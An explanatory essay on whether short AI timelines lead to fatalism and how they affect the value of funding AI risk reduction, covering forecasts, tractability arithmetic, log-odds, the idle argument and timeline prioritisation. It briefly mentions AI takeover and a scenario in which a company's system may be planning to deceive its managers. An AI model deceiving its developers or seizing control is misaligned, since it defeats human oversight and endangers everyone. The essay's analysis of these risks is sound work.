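# Short AI timelines, fatalism, and the willingness to fund risk reduction

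## What the claim about short timelines and fatalism says

In debates over the future of AI, a timeline is a person's estimate of when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI able to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A good timeline spreads probability over many dates. People with short timelines put substantial probability on arrival within about five years. Many of them also fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. Some of those who fear a takeover conclude that nothing they do now can matter, while others conclude that they must do more, and do it sooner.

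Both reactions appeared within five days of each other in November 2026. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably overtake the best human AI researchers during 2027. They rushed the post out, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow work on the most advanced systems. On 15 November, Worley (2026) explained in *Giving Up on Saving the World* why he had stopped trying to save the world from superintelligent AI, a task he had set himself at 19 and kept at for 25 years. The short timeline was one of his reasons. He has given up hope of averting catastrophe alone, but he still believes that many people acting together can do it, and he still writes to his political representatives.

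### Pessimism, fatalism and triage

Someone who says "there is no time left" may be expressing pessimism, fatalism or a decision to do triage, and each calls for a different reply.

Pessimism is a high estimate of the probability of catastrophe. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest round in September 2026 from answers it collected in December 2024. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. Such an estimate doesn't show whether the respondent thinks effort helps. Two researchers could both answer 10% even if one thinks safety work has already reduced the risk from 30% and the other thinks nobody can change it.

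Fatalism is the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever one does. The word also covers acting as if this were true, even by someone who would never say so. Someone certain that AI will turn out well regardless of what anybody does is as much a fatalist as someone certain of doom. A person can also be fatalistic about her own efforts while thinking that a larger group could succeed, which is roughly Worley's position. Psychologists who study responses to threats distinguish the beliefs involved. Response efficacy is the belief that an action would reduce the threat, self-efficacy is the belief that one can take that action oneself, and collective efficacy is the belief that one's group can. A person can lose any one of these and keep the others. Vladimir Nesov remarked in a comment under Worley's essay that even a thorough fatalist has no particular reason to stop trying, because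 if nothing he can do matters, giving up does not matter either, and he might as well keep stepping in the right direction.

Triage means moving effort to where it still counts. A researcher who drops a project that would become useful in 2032 for one that could help next year is responding to a short timeline, but she is acting on the belief that her effort matters. An outsider who sees only the abandoned project could easily mistake her for a fatalist. Seru (2026), in *Against Desperation*, similarly gives up on one route to a good outcome and chooses another. She expects no meaningful pause in AI development, and she thinks AI better than top human experts will likely exist within three years and won't be as obedient as its developers want. She hears many people say that the game is over at that point, but she disagrees and hopes that humans and AI systems can flourish side by side.

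### Three questions

The claim that short timelines breed fatalism runs together three questions that need different evidence.

Whether a short timeline makes risk reduction less worthwhile is a question about reasons, and a philosopher could work on it without studying anyone who expects a short timeline.

Whether believing in a short timeline makes people stop trying is a question about causes. People may despair or carry on without good reason, so no argument about whether despair is justified could establish how they respond.

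The question is whether beliefs about tractability determine what people will fund. Tractability is how much of a problem an added unit of effort or money would solve. Economists measure support for risk reduction by willingness to pay, the most that a person or a society would give up for a stated reduction in risk. A donor may offer nothing because a problem seems terrible but hopeless, or because it seems trivial.

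Long timelines can also serve as an excuse for inaction. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and about 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "is too far away to be worth worrying about". The survey used AGI to mean AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. If distant AI is not worth worrying about and imminent AI leaves no time to act, then work is only justified when AI is at some intermediate distance, which is a reason to doubt at least one of the two arguments. Field's respondents were also inconsistent, which suggests that what people say about timelines is only a loose guide to what they think others should do. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so if everyone answered both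 items, at least 19% endorsed that concern while calling AGI too distant to worry about.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists, who try to find where a given sum of money or a career does the most good, compare problems by three factors. Scale is how much good it would do to solve a given share of the problem. Neglectedness is how little effort or money already goes to it. Tractability sits between them. Multiplied together, they give the good that an extra dollar does:

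good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

This invented example changes only the middle factor. Suppose a field of safety research spends $200 million a year, and completely solving its problem would lower the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Each 1% solved then lowers it by 0.1 points. An extra $1 million raises the field's resources by 0.5%. With plenty of time, suppose a 1% increase in resources solves 0.2% of the problem. The extra $1 million then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000.

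With a shorter timeline, much of the research cannot finish. If the same 1% increase then solves only 0.05% of the problem, the extra million lowers the risk by 0.0025 percentage points, or 1 chance in 40,000.

These results are marginal effects, meaning the change in the probability of a good outcome from one more unit of effort. In the example, the marginal effect falls by three quarters but stays above zero. The fatalist's answer would require the middle factor to be zero. A funder could withdraw well before that point, as a matter of triage. If another project would raise the probability of a good outcome by 1 in 20,000 for the same million, she should fund the research under the long timeline but not under the short one.

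A shorter timeline would usually change the other two factors too. Suppose someone who adopts a shorter timeline also becomes more pessimistic, and now thinks a full solution would remove 20 percentage points of risk instead of 10. The extra million then buys 1 chance in 20,000, which is half the original figure instead of a quarter. Pessimism by itself can therefore be a reason to spend more. An early deadline also reduces the total that everyone else will have spent by then, so each new dollar is a larger percentage increase.

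The formula is true by definition because the middle terms cancel. It fails for a problem on which nobody has spent anything, since any sum is then an infinite percentage increase. It is useful for showing where people disagree. Two people can agree on a date for transformative AI and on the risk, and still differ a hundredfold over how much of the problem another million would solve.

### How far apart the forecasts are

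Forecasts made in 2026 differ by decades, partly because the forecasters are predicting different things. Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, a system so good that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the panel's AGI must outperform professionals in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost. In July 2026, the public forecasting site Metaculus gave dates between these, with "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the more demanding "first general AI system" in October 2032.

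The wording of a survey question alone can move a forecast by half a century. When AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, their 50% date was 2042. When it asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098, and Portfolio notes that AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several endpoints that people mean when they talk about timelines, from the automation of AI research to visible takeover to human death. The endpoint that matters most for fatalism is what he calls the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point may not coincide with any capability milestone.

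The newest short forecasts rest on disputed evidence. Early in November METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that AI development at Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier pace. Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. But Anthropic redacted the most important data, and OpenAI soon afterwards found only a small speed-up on a similar measure of its own progress, as Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends imply. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found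 that experts had underestimated progress and that superforecasters, people with proven records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it even more. His result is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but it gives little support for 2027. Even Mowshowitz, who shares much of the alarm, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher by 2027 at under 50%.

A short forecast is also less fatalistic than it sounds. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has stated its dates on the condition that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slowed development, that condition would no longer hold and the dates would no longer apply.

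### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can test whether "there is little time" implies "effort is wasted", and which extra premises that inference needs, but it cannot predict how a frightened person will behave. Rough estimates add numbers, usually for leverage, the expected good that a given effort does if a particular timeline is correct. These numbers are mostly somebody's judgement, but stating them lets others dispute that judgement. Formal models start from stated assumptions and derive how much a society should spend on safety. One common assumption is a time of perils, a limited period of high existential risk followed by lasting safety if humanity survives it. If that assumption is false, the recommended sum may be wrong too.

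Experiments are the best evidence on causes. If a researcher tells a random half of the participants that AI is near, she can attribute the difference between the two halves to the message. But she usually measures a reaction minutes after participants read a text, often an intention or a small donation, and a career spent under a short timeline may affect people quite differently.

Surveys show how common a belief is and which other beliefs accompany it. Short timelines were uncommon among the 1,026 Swedes whom Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed in 2024 for *When Will AI Transform Society?*. Only 28.4% thought that AI would ever do all types of jobs as well as humans, and the expected dates for that milestone were mostly more than 20 years away. People who already believe in short timelines are therefore unusual, and their feelings may not predict how the public would react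 to hearing the forecast for the first time. A survey that found more despair among them would also not show that short timelines caused it, since despairing people may be more likely to believe in short timelines.

Records of conduct, such as resignations, grants and changes of research plan, are useful because the stakes were real. Their weakness is that several things tend to change at once. Worley mentions the short timeline to superintelligence, but he also mentions a concussion in July, a larger role at his job, and that the most useful work had moved into policy and politics, which he had long avoided. If he had reported only the timeline and his decision to stop, his case would have looked like clear evidence that short timelines make people give up.

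## The argument that too little time makes effort pointless

Worley gave several reasons for stopping, and the short timeline was only one of them. On its own, a short timeline supports an argument that runs like this, for someone who expects the decisive moment in about five years:

1. Within about five years AI will pass the point of no return.
2. Humanity will come through safely only if it has something by then that it lacks today, such as a tested method for making powerful AI safe, a law or treaty that restrains developers, or many more trained people.
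3. Each of these takes more than five years to produce, however much money anyone spends.
4. Work begun now will therefore mature after the point of no return.
5. Work that matures after that point cannot change the outcome.
6. So work begun now is pointless.

The argument rests mainly on the claim that more money cannot make up for too little time. A researcher can't design her second experiment until she has seen the results of the first. Suppose a research programme would take ten years with its present staff, of which six are steps that must follow one another and four would go faster with more people. Ten times the staff would shorten the programme to 6.4 years, and unlimited money would shorten it to six. If only five years are left, no budget is large enough. Regulation also has to happen in sequence, since legislators must agree on a text before an agency can hire inspectors, and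 the inspectors must learn the job before they can enforce the law. Training researchers takes years too, so a student who starts a doctorate today may finish too late to help.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The first premise replaces a range of possible dates with a single date. Even Lifland and colleagues, whose forecasts are among the shortest, leave plenty of room for later dates. If a project needs eight years, and there is a 30% chance that the point of no return is more than eight years away, the project keeps about 30% of its value. In a comment on Vladimir Nesov's essay *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), David Manheim similarly objects that people treat the outcome they think most likely as if it were certain. He adds that superintelligence could still be a long way off even if something close to AGI comes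 soon.

The argument also requires every useful kind of work to be too slow, which is hard to believe. A company can run an extra safety test next month or tighten the security around a model within the year. Unfinished research may also be useful if early AI systems capable of research can complete it. Someone who accepts that basic research started now will come too late therefore has a reason to triage by moving to faster work.

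### An exchange about being "screwed"

Few people defend all six steps. More often they say that success under a short timeline is so unlikely that effort there is wasted. A Cambridge assistant professor who had defended an academic career in *AI x-risk reduction: why I chose academia over industry* came close to this view in an online update in September 2022. People new to AI safety kept citing short timelines as a reason to join a company. The professor answered that universities are good at training and credentialing people quickly, which was probably worth more than direct work even if timelines were fairly short. The professor added that it "seems plausible that we are just screwed on short timelines", and that somewhat longer ones might be more tractable. The professor also thought that short timelines might be less neglected because so many people were concentrating on them.

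A commenter replied that each hour of direct work would count for far more if timelines were short, because the problem would be more neglected. If the field kept growing at its 2022 pace, a 20-year timeline might draw almost 1,000 times as much total effort as a five-year one. After allowing for tractability, the commenter estimated that each decade of delay reduces the value of impact about tenfold. Another reader guessed three- to fivefold.

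These are guesses, and they aren't very consistent with each other. A thousandfold difference over 15 years is a hundredfold per decade, but the commenter's final calculation used only twentyfold for neglectedness. The commenter also granted that very effective recruitment and training over 20 years could outweigh the penalty. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) tries to estimate how the two timelines compare in leverage. Most importantly for fatalism, the commenter acknowledged that the reply fails if success under a short timeline is essentially impossible, or if somebody knows almost exactly how much effort the problem needs.

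### From "success is unlikely" to "effort adds little"

A low chance of success does not by itself show that effort adds little. The relation between the two is easier to see in log-odds. The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose a large programme of safety work adds 0.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65. If the chance of survival starts at 5%, the odds rise from 0.053 (1 to 19) to 0.087, and the chance of survival rises to about 8%.

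| Chance of survival without the work | With the work | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.9% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 3.7 |
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 |
| 5% | 8.0% | 3.0 |
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.06 |

A small amount of work raises the chance of survival, *p*, by roughly *p*(1 − *p*) times the log-odds it adds. For the same addition to the log-odds, this gain is largest when *p* is 50% and shrinks as *p* approaches 0% or 100%. Someone whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises from 10% to 50% should think that the same work does more than three times as much good. Even at a 95% chance of catastrophe, the work does more good than at 5%.

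The work helps much less if doom is nearly certain. At a 1% chance of survival, it raises that chance by about a twentieth as much as it would at even odds, and at 0.1%, by less than a hundredth as much. A funder with other good uses for the money could reasonably spend it elsewhere at that point. But the work still wouldn't be pointless at 1%, because raising the chance of survival by 0.6 percentage points in a world of eight billion people saves about 50 million lives on average.

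The table assumes that the work adds 0.5 to the log-odds of survival whatever the starting chance, but a short timeline could lower that figure too. If a short timeline cuts the chance of survival from 50% to 5% and also halves the work's effect on the log-odds, the gain falls from 12.2 percentage points to 1.3. Most of the fatalist's argument still holds if its conclusion is that effort achieves less, rather than nothing.

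### When effort has to reach a threshold

Log-odds suit problems where every bit of work helps a little, but some problems have a threshold. A treaty that leaves out one leading developer may achieve nothing, and a safety method that works in every important case but the last may be no better than one that fails in the first. Suppose everyone knows that success takes 100 units of effort and that the field will manage only ten before the deadline. The fatalist is then right that an eleventh unit would add nothing. If the field had already reached 99, one more unit would decide the outcome.

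But nobody knows how much effort AI safety needs. Suppose the best guess is ten times what the field will manage in time. If that guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, there is about a 16% chance that the field will do enough anyway, and doubling its effort raises the chance to 24%. If the guess is probably right to within a factor of 1.8, the chance is only about 0.0045%, and doubling the effort raises it to about 0.31%. (Both cases use a bell curve over the logarithm of the effort required, with the stated factor as one standard deviation.) The second case is nearly hopeless only because the same guess is held with more confidence. A fatalist who relies on a threshold therefore has to claim precise knowledge of how hard an unsolved problem is.

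*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* assumes the opposite, that each doubling of resources solves a similar share of a problem. Its baseline is a 10% chance of a solution per doubling, which fits a problem whose required effort could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range, with each doubling equally likely to be the one that is enough. On this assumption, a short timeline doesn't change the value of a doubling, and it makes the doubling cheaper because the field will have spent less by the deadline. The weak point is again the serial steps, since twice the money may not buy twice the finished work in the time left. Any model of how much to spend has to include an assumption about this.

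### Dying with dignity and playing to your outs

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted an essay for people whose views match the bottom of the table. He thought humanity was almost certain to fail at making advanced AI safe, and would hardly try. He wrote that people find it hard to stay motivated when doubling the chance of survival takes it "from 0% to 0%". He proposed that they aim to help humanity "die with dignity", with dignity measured in log-odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds adds one bit of dignity, whether the odds start at one in a hundred or one in a million. The programme in the table would add about 0.7 bits in every row.

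*MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds* lists three ways out for a person who wants survival but believes that nothing she can do makes it likely. She can change her psychology, which people have rarely managed. She can change her beliefs and decide that something will work after all. Or she can change her goal, as Yudkowsky suggests, from an outcome that either happens or doesn't to a quantity her work can always increase.

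The new goal seldom changes which safety project she should choose, because whatever raises the overall chance of survival also raises its log-odds. But it does change how she should weigh safety against everything else. The programme is worth as much at a 0.1% chance of survival as at 50% if she counts log-odds, but almost 190 times less at 0.1% if she counts lives saved. Yudkowsky's own effort fit the lives-saved measure better than the log-odds one. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed to be around 50%, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now taking some time partly off.

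He also warned against the opposite mistake of assuming that a long shot will work because everyone dies if it doesn't. People who reason this way usually do it more than once. After three such assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a 0.8% chance of being real. Their schemes also take resources from people who might be able to use unexpected luck.

Yudkowsky posted the essay on April Fool's Day, but Ladish had heard him say nearly all of it on other days and took it seriously. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepts the strategy but objects to the name, which reminds him of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He takes his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will almost always lose if she only tries to limit the damage. Instead, she works out which cards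 could still win her the game, her "outs", and plays so that she can use them if she draws them. Ladish admits that this approach could tempt people to bet on comfortable fantasies. His answer is that someone who sees no outs should spend her time looking for some, such as new safety methods, talented researchers, or policies that would allow more time. He also thinks it is fine to work on one necessary part of a plan even when the other parts will probably fail.

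The replies to Yudkowsky were mixed on whether either phrase keeps people working. One reader called his goal emotionally "tantamount to giving up" and expected to fight less hard for it. Another said that learning how little the experts had to offer had finally convinced them to try to solve the problem themselves. MIRI kept working, and in 2024 it expected to put policy and communications ahead of research.

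### The idle argument

Yudkowsky and Ladish both think that effort improves the odds, if only slightly. A strict fatalist denies even that. One ancient argument for strict fatalism is the idle argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* calls the lazy argument. Cicero, in *De Fato* (*On Fate*), set it out in about 44 BC. It concerns a sick man who is wondering whether to call a doctor. Ferreira (2012), in *Is Diogenianus … a Source for Chrysippus' Reply to the Idle Argument?*, puts it in roughly this form:

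1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero noticed that the argument works just as well without fate, if we assume that one of the two predictions has always been true. It also works for AI, if "humanity survives" replaces "you recover" and "work on safety" replaces "call a doctor". It doesn't depend on how much time is left, so if it were sound, effort would be just as pointless with a century left.

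The argument's flaw is in the phrase "whether or not". As Ferreira explains, it implies that the patient doesn't need the doctor if he is going to recover, and that the doctor would not be enough to save him if he is going to die. Neither claim follows from the fact that an outcome is certain. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed in fate, replied that many outcomes are fated together with the actions that produce them. If Laius is fated to father Oedipus, he is also fated to sleep with a woman. Ferreira discusses another of Chrysippus's examples, in which someone predicts that a boxer called Hegesarchus will leave the ring untouched. It would be absurd for Hegesarchus to drop his guard on hearing this, because his guard is the reason for the prediction.

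Forecasts about AI can also depend on how much people are expected to do about the risk. If the median researcher in AI Impacts' survey assumed that safety work would continue when she put the risk at 10%, then stopping the work because the risk is so low would remove a protection her estimate relied on. A forecast of near-certain doom might assume that hardly anyone will try to prevent it.

Chrysippus allowed that some outcomes are fixed whatever anyone does. Cicero's example is that Socrates will die on a particular day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls the example "quite inapt" because the day Socrates dies depends on what he does. Ferreira reports that the historian of philosophy Susanne Bobzien saw a loophole in a reading that takes the example at face value. If some deaths are fixed regardless and nobody can tell which, the patient can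 again ask why he should bother with a doctor.

The philosopher Carneades thought the reply too subtle and attacked fate itself. He argued that if earlier causes settle everything, nothing is in our power, yet some things plainly are. His objection threatens human freedom, but it doesn't make the idle argument sound, because a doctor can still cure a patient who was always going to call him.

The idle argument fails, but Chrysippus's reply can't show that AI catastrophe is avoidable. Unlike the idle argument, the argument from short timelines gives a reason why effort would fail, which is that work to reduce the risk would take longer to succeed than the catastrophe would take to arrive. Only evidence about how long effective work takes and how much time remains can answer that argument.

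### How shared fatalism can fulfil itself

A prediction that nobody will try can come true because people believe it. Suppose 100 people could campaign for a treaty. If none of them does, the log-odds of success are −5, a chance of about 0.7%. Each campaigner adds 0.05 to the log-odds, so all 100 would raise the chance to 50%. Each person is willing to join if that adds at least half a percentage point to the chance of success.

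Someone who expects to campaign alone would add only 0.03 points, so she stays at home, but she would add 1.25 points and join if she expected the other 99 to. She needs to expect about 59 others before joining is worthwhile. If everyone expects fewer than that, nobody joins and the chance stays at 0.7%. If everyone expects more, all of them join and the chance is 50%. Either expectation turns out to be correct, and people who stay at home never learn what they could have done. No one is mistaken about her own marginal effect, so telling each person separately to try harder wouldn't help, because she needs a reason to expect the others to join.

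In one online discussion of what to do if AGI were a year away, a participant said that outsiders could do nothing for safety research and might as well concentrate on staying alive until then. Another compared the situation to voting, where one vote achieves nothing but many can achieve something. The first rejected the comparison because even a losing vote adds to a total that might matter in a later election, and in this case there would be no later election. That answer is somewhat persuasive about research but less so about politics, where the second participant hoped that enough worried citizens could make politicians act before AGI arrived.

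The same problem can arise among companies. In a scenario Yudkowsky sketched, managers learn that their system may be planning to deceive them but carry on, partly because rivals are close behind. If each company expects the others to continue, none stops.

Fatalism is self-fulfilling only when people's efforts strengthen one another. If donors fund the best projects first, other people's despair leaves good projects unfunded, and a donor who notices has more reason to give. Shared fatalism is therefore more dangerous for treaties and pauses, which depend on many parties acting together, than for separate research grants.

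### Safety work that makes the failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety work could do harm, whereas the arguments so far imply that at worst it has no effect. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so a bystander who hands it over may turn a fall that would have broken a few bones into one that kills her.

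The AI version has four premises. First, a safety failure will occur, which Cappelen and colleagues define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Second, the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be. Third, safety work delays the first failure until AI is more powerful. Fourth, nobody should do what they expect to make things worse. If all four are true, people should stop doing this kind of safety work. A short timeline would strengthen the argument, because the faster AI gains power, the more harm we should expect a year's delay to add.

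The three philosophers offer this as a puzzle and ask defenders of safety work which premise they reject. An optimist would deny that failure is certain and hope that safety improves faster than danger grows. The philosophers reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people, and that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while destruction needs no precision. Even if AI systems help to build the safeguards, a brief period in which danger gets ahead of safety could be enough for catastrophe. They also consider a version close to Ladish's, on which safety work is rational as long as it leaves some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and say that they are "not convinced".

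Another reply is to adopt measures that limit the damage from failures. Cappelen and colleagues think these measures will run into the same human limits and may delay some failures until they are larger. But they grant that, in the climbing analogy, handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because they make the climb safer and give a falling climber something to grab.

The most damaging reply is that we should count later failures as well as the first. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much bigger, but you should obviously still save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the terrorist, but answer that nobody can be sure an AI catastrophe is coming regardless, that a small disaster might prompt people to prevent a larger one,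 and that AI which seems safe could attract money and make the catastrophe happen sooner. They concede that the overall calculation is complicated.

Whether withholding safety work would save lives depends mostly on what people do after a small failure. Suppose that without safety work, an early accident kills a million people and frightens governments into stopping AI development for good. With safety work, there is a 10% chance of no failure and a 90% chance of one that kills everybody. Withholding the work would then save about seven billion lives on average. But if developers patch the system after the early accident and carry on to the same final catastrophe, withholding the work loses 800 million lives on average, plus the deaths in the accident. Cappelen and colleagues mention the possibility that a mild failure would not stop AI development but a worse one would. They call that view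 somewhat naive, but say they have no conclusive argument against it.

Someone who accepts all four premises still has plenty to do, because the bystander can try to talk the climber down. Cappelen and colleagues say their argument might support policies such as a ban on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware.

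## Estimates of where effort counts most: short or long timelines

Someone who rejects fatalism still has to decide which timeline to plan for. The same effort may do more good under a less likely timeline, so a planner multiplies the probability of each timeline by how much she could reduce risk under it. Suppose she gives a 20% chance to AI research becoming fully automated in 2027 and a 40% chance to 2035. One project would lower the risk of an AI takeover by two percentage points under the 2027 timeline, and another would lower it by one point under the 2035 timeline. Each project then lowers the overall risk by 0.4 points, so she has no reason to prefer the second just because 2035 is more likely.

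### The case for short timelines

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in a comment on an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord that most people should focus on short timelines. He gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He thinks these early dates are likely enough to justify the focus, and that work has more leverage if AI comes early. Fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, and the world will have changed less, so it is easier to aim the work well. He also thinks that short timelines are riskier, which leaves more risk to remove, and that people reason better about things that are close and concrete. He expects work aimed at an early date to remain fairly useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at a late date tends to be less useful if AI comes early.

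Higher risk makes work more valuable only up to a point, because work that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of survival does the most good when the odds are even. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance and later arrival 80%. If the risk of catastrophe is 30% under early arrival and 5% under late, the work does about 4.4 times as much good in the early case, which slightly more than makes up for the lower probability. If the risks are 95% and 50%, the work does only about a fifth as much good in the early case, and after accounting for the probabilities, the late timeline deserves about 20 times the weight. Two planners who agree on the dates and on early arrival being more dangerous can therefore rightly choose opposite timelines if they disagree about how large the risks are.

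In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney gives one reason to focus on short timelines and one to focus on longer ones. The first, which he calls "firefighting", is that someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall will probably think most of the danger comes from AI arriving unusually early. The second is Ladish's advice to "play to your outs", which favours longer timelines for someone who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless if AI arrives early.

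tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, credits Greenblatt with the argument for short timelines and applies it to a career decision. A student is considering a master's degree in public policy that would take up 2027 and 2028 and make her 40% more effective in each year until 2036. Greenblatt had endorsed a rough division of how much the decisions made in each period will matter for AI's effect on the world. tlevin multiplies each share by a guess at leverage and scales the results to add up to 100%.

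| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without the multipliers, the degree scores slightly higher than starting work at once, by 63 points to 60, because the student loses the first 15 points of importance but gets 1.4 times the next 45. With the multipliers, she gets about 60 points by studying and 87 by starting work. The result depends on the threefold multiplier, and tlevin says these numbers are quite possibly "totally wrong". They come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question.

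### How much neglectedness is worth

People were arguing that early arrival is neglected long before AI seemed close. In 2014 a reader told Ord that if AI might come in either 10 or 50 years, a researcher starting now would supply a larger share of all safety work in the 10-year case. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned the idea into a model. He compared AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with AI arriving "later", in the 50 years after that:

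value of soon work / value of later work = (probability of soon / probability of later) × (relevance of soon work / relevance of later work) × (total work if later / total work if soon)

Relevance is how well today's work fits the problem people eventually face, and it is usually higher for a problem that will arrive soon. The last factor measures neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work. Under that assumption, an extra year of work does a tenth as much good in a field that will receive ten times as much work in total.

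He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their guesses. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these guesses, work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable as work aimed at later arrival, even though they thought early arrival much less likely.

This calculation leaves out the additional people and money that current work attracts. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, effort grows exponentially, so anyone who adds 1% to all the work done so far also adds 1% to the total at the deadline, whenever that falls. Neglectedness therefore depends only on past work. His colleagues' median guess was that three times as much past work had gone into preparing for later arrival as for early arrival. Multiplying that ratio by the same 0.22 makes work on early arrival about two-thirds as valuable as work on later arrival.

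Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. The guesses also varied so widely that the first model's ratio ranges from about 0.12, using the lowest guess for every factor, to about 150, using the highest. He concluded that neither kind of work was likely to beat the other by several orders of magnitude, and that switching from one colleague's guesses to another's might reverse the answer.

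His "soon" ended in 2035, and forecasts have since moved towards that date. The Metaculus date of October 2032 for a "first general AI system" would raise the probability ratio from 0.22 to 1 or more. If the other median estimates stayed the same, work that assumes short timelines would count for more in both models. But those estimates would probably have changed too, because far more people now work on the problem.

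### The case for longer timelines

Longer timelines give people time to raise money, train researchers and learn which problems matter. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years of that growth would multiply the community's resources by a factor of two to six.

Growth makes more units of effort available later but also makes each one less valuable, which weakens the case for planning for later dates. If the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total work, a donor whose money grows only as fast as the whole field buys the same increase in that chance at either date. Her money achieves more at the later date only if her own resources grow faster than everyone else's, or if the field learns to use them better.

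Research may be worth more once a threat is better understood. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that we are "nearsighted" about distant threats and often work on the wrong problem. He guessed that specific research done then could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work that helped the field grow or choose a better direction could be worth ten times as much. Nearsightedness is therefore a reason to do specific research later if AI is far off, and to value today's research more highly if AI is close.

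The case for slow projects is simpler. In *Broad timelines*, Ord (2026) estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect and that transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. The chance that AI arrives first therefore reduces the expected value of a new book by only 20%. He had once assumed that there was no time to write another. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, and he thinks a person whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should still choose it about half the time. The best option is often several times better than the next one, so it can remain the best choice even after a large discount.

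Some slow projects also grow. Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to give much of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people had joined by 2026. Ord wants governments and universities to prepare more for advanced AI arriving early. He suspects that people already working on AI risk do too little to prepare for it arriving later, although he agrees that neglectedness favours direct work now and sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

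### Forethought's three scenarios

In January 2026, Mia Taylor and MacAskill published a comparison for Forethought of three possible dates for fully automated AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Most of their conclusions depend on how they describe the world in each case.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds transformative AI. AI systems improve their own software quickly, which makes it easier for one company or government to gain a decisive lead. No binding international agreement exists. The safety community is rich from its investments in AI companies but has too little time to spend most of the money well.

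By 2035, people and governments will have had a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as today's. The United States will probably still lead, but China might, and new companies may have replaced the current leaders. By 2045, the two countries will have roughly equal chances of leading, and progress after automation will probably be slower, which would give people more time to use roughly human-level AI to prepare for stronger systems.

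### Preventing takeover or improving what follows

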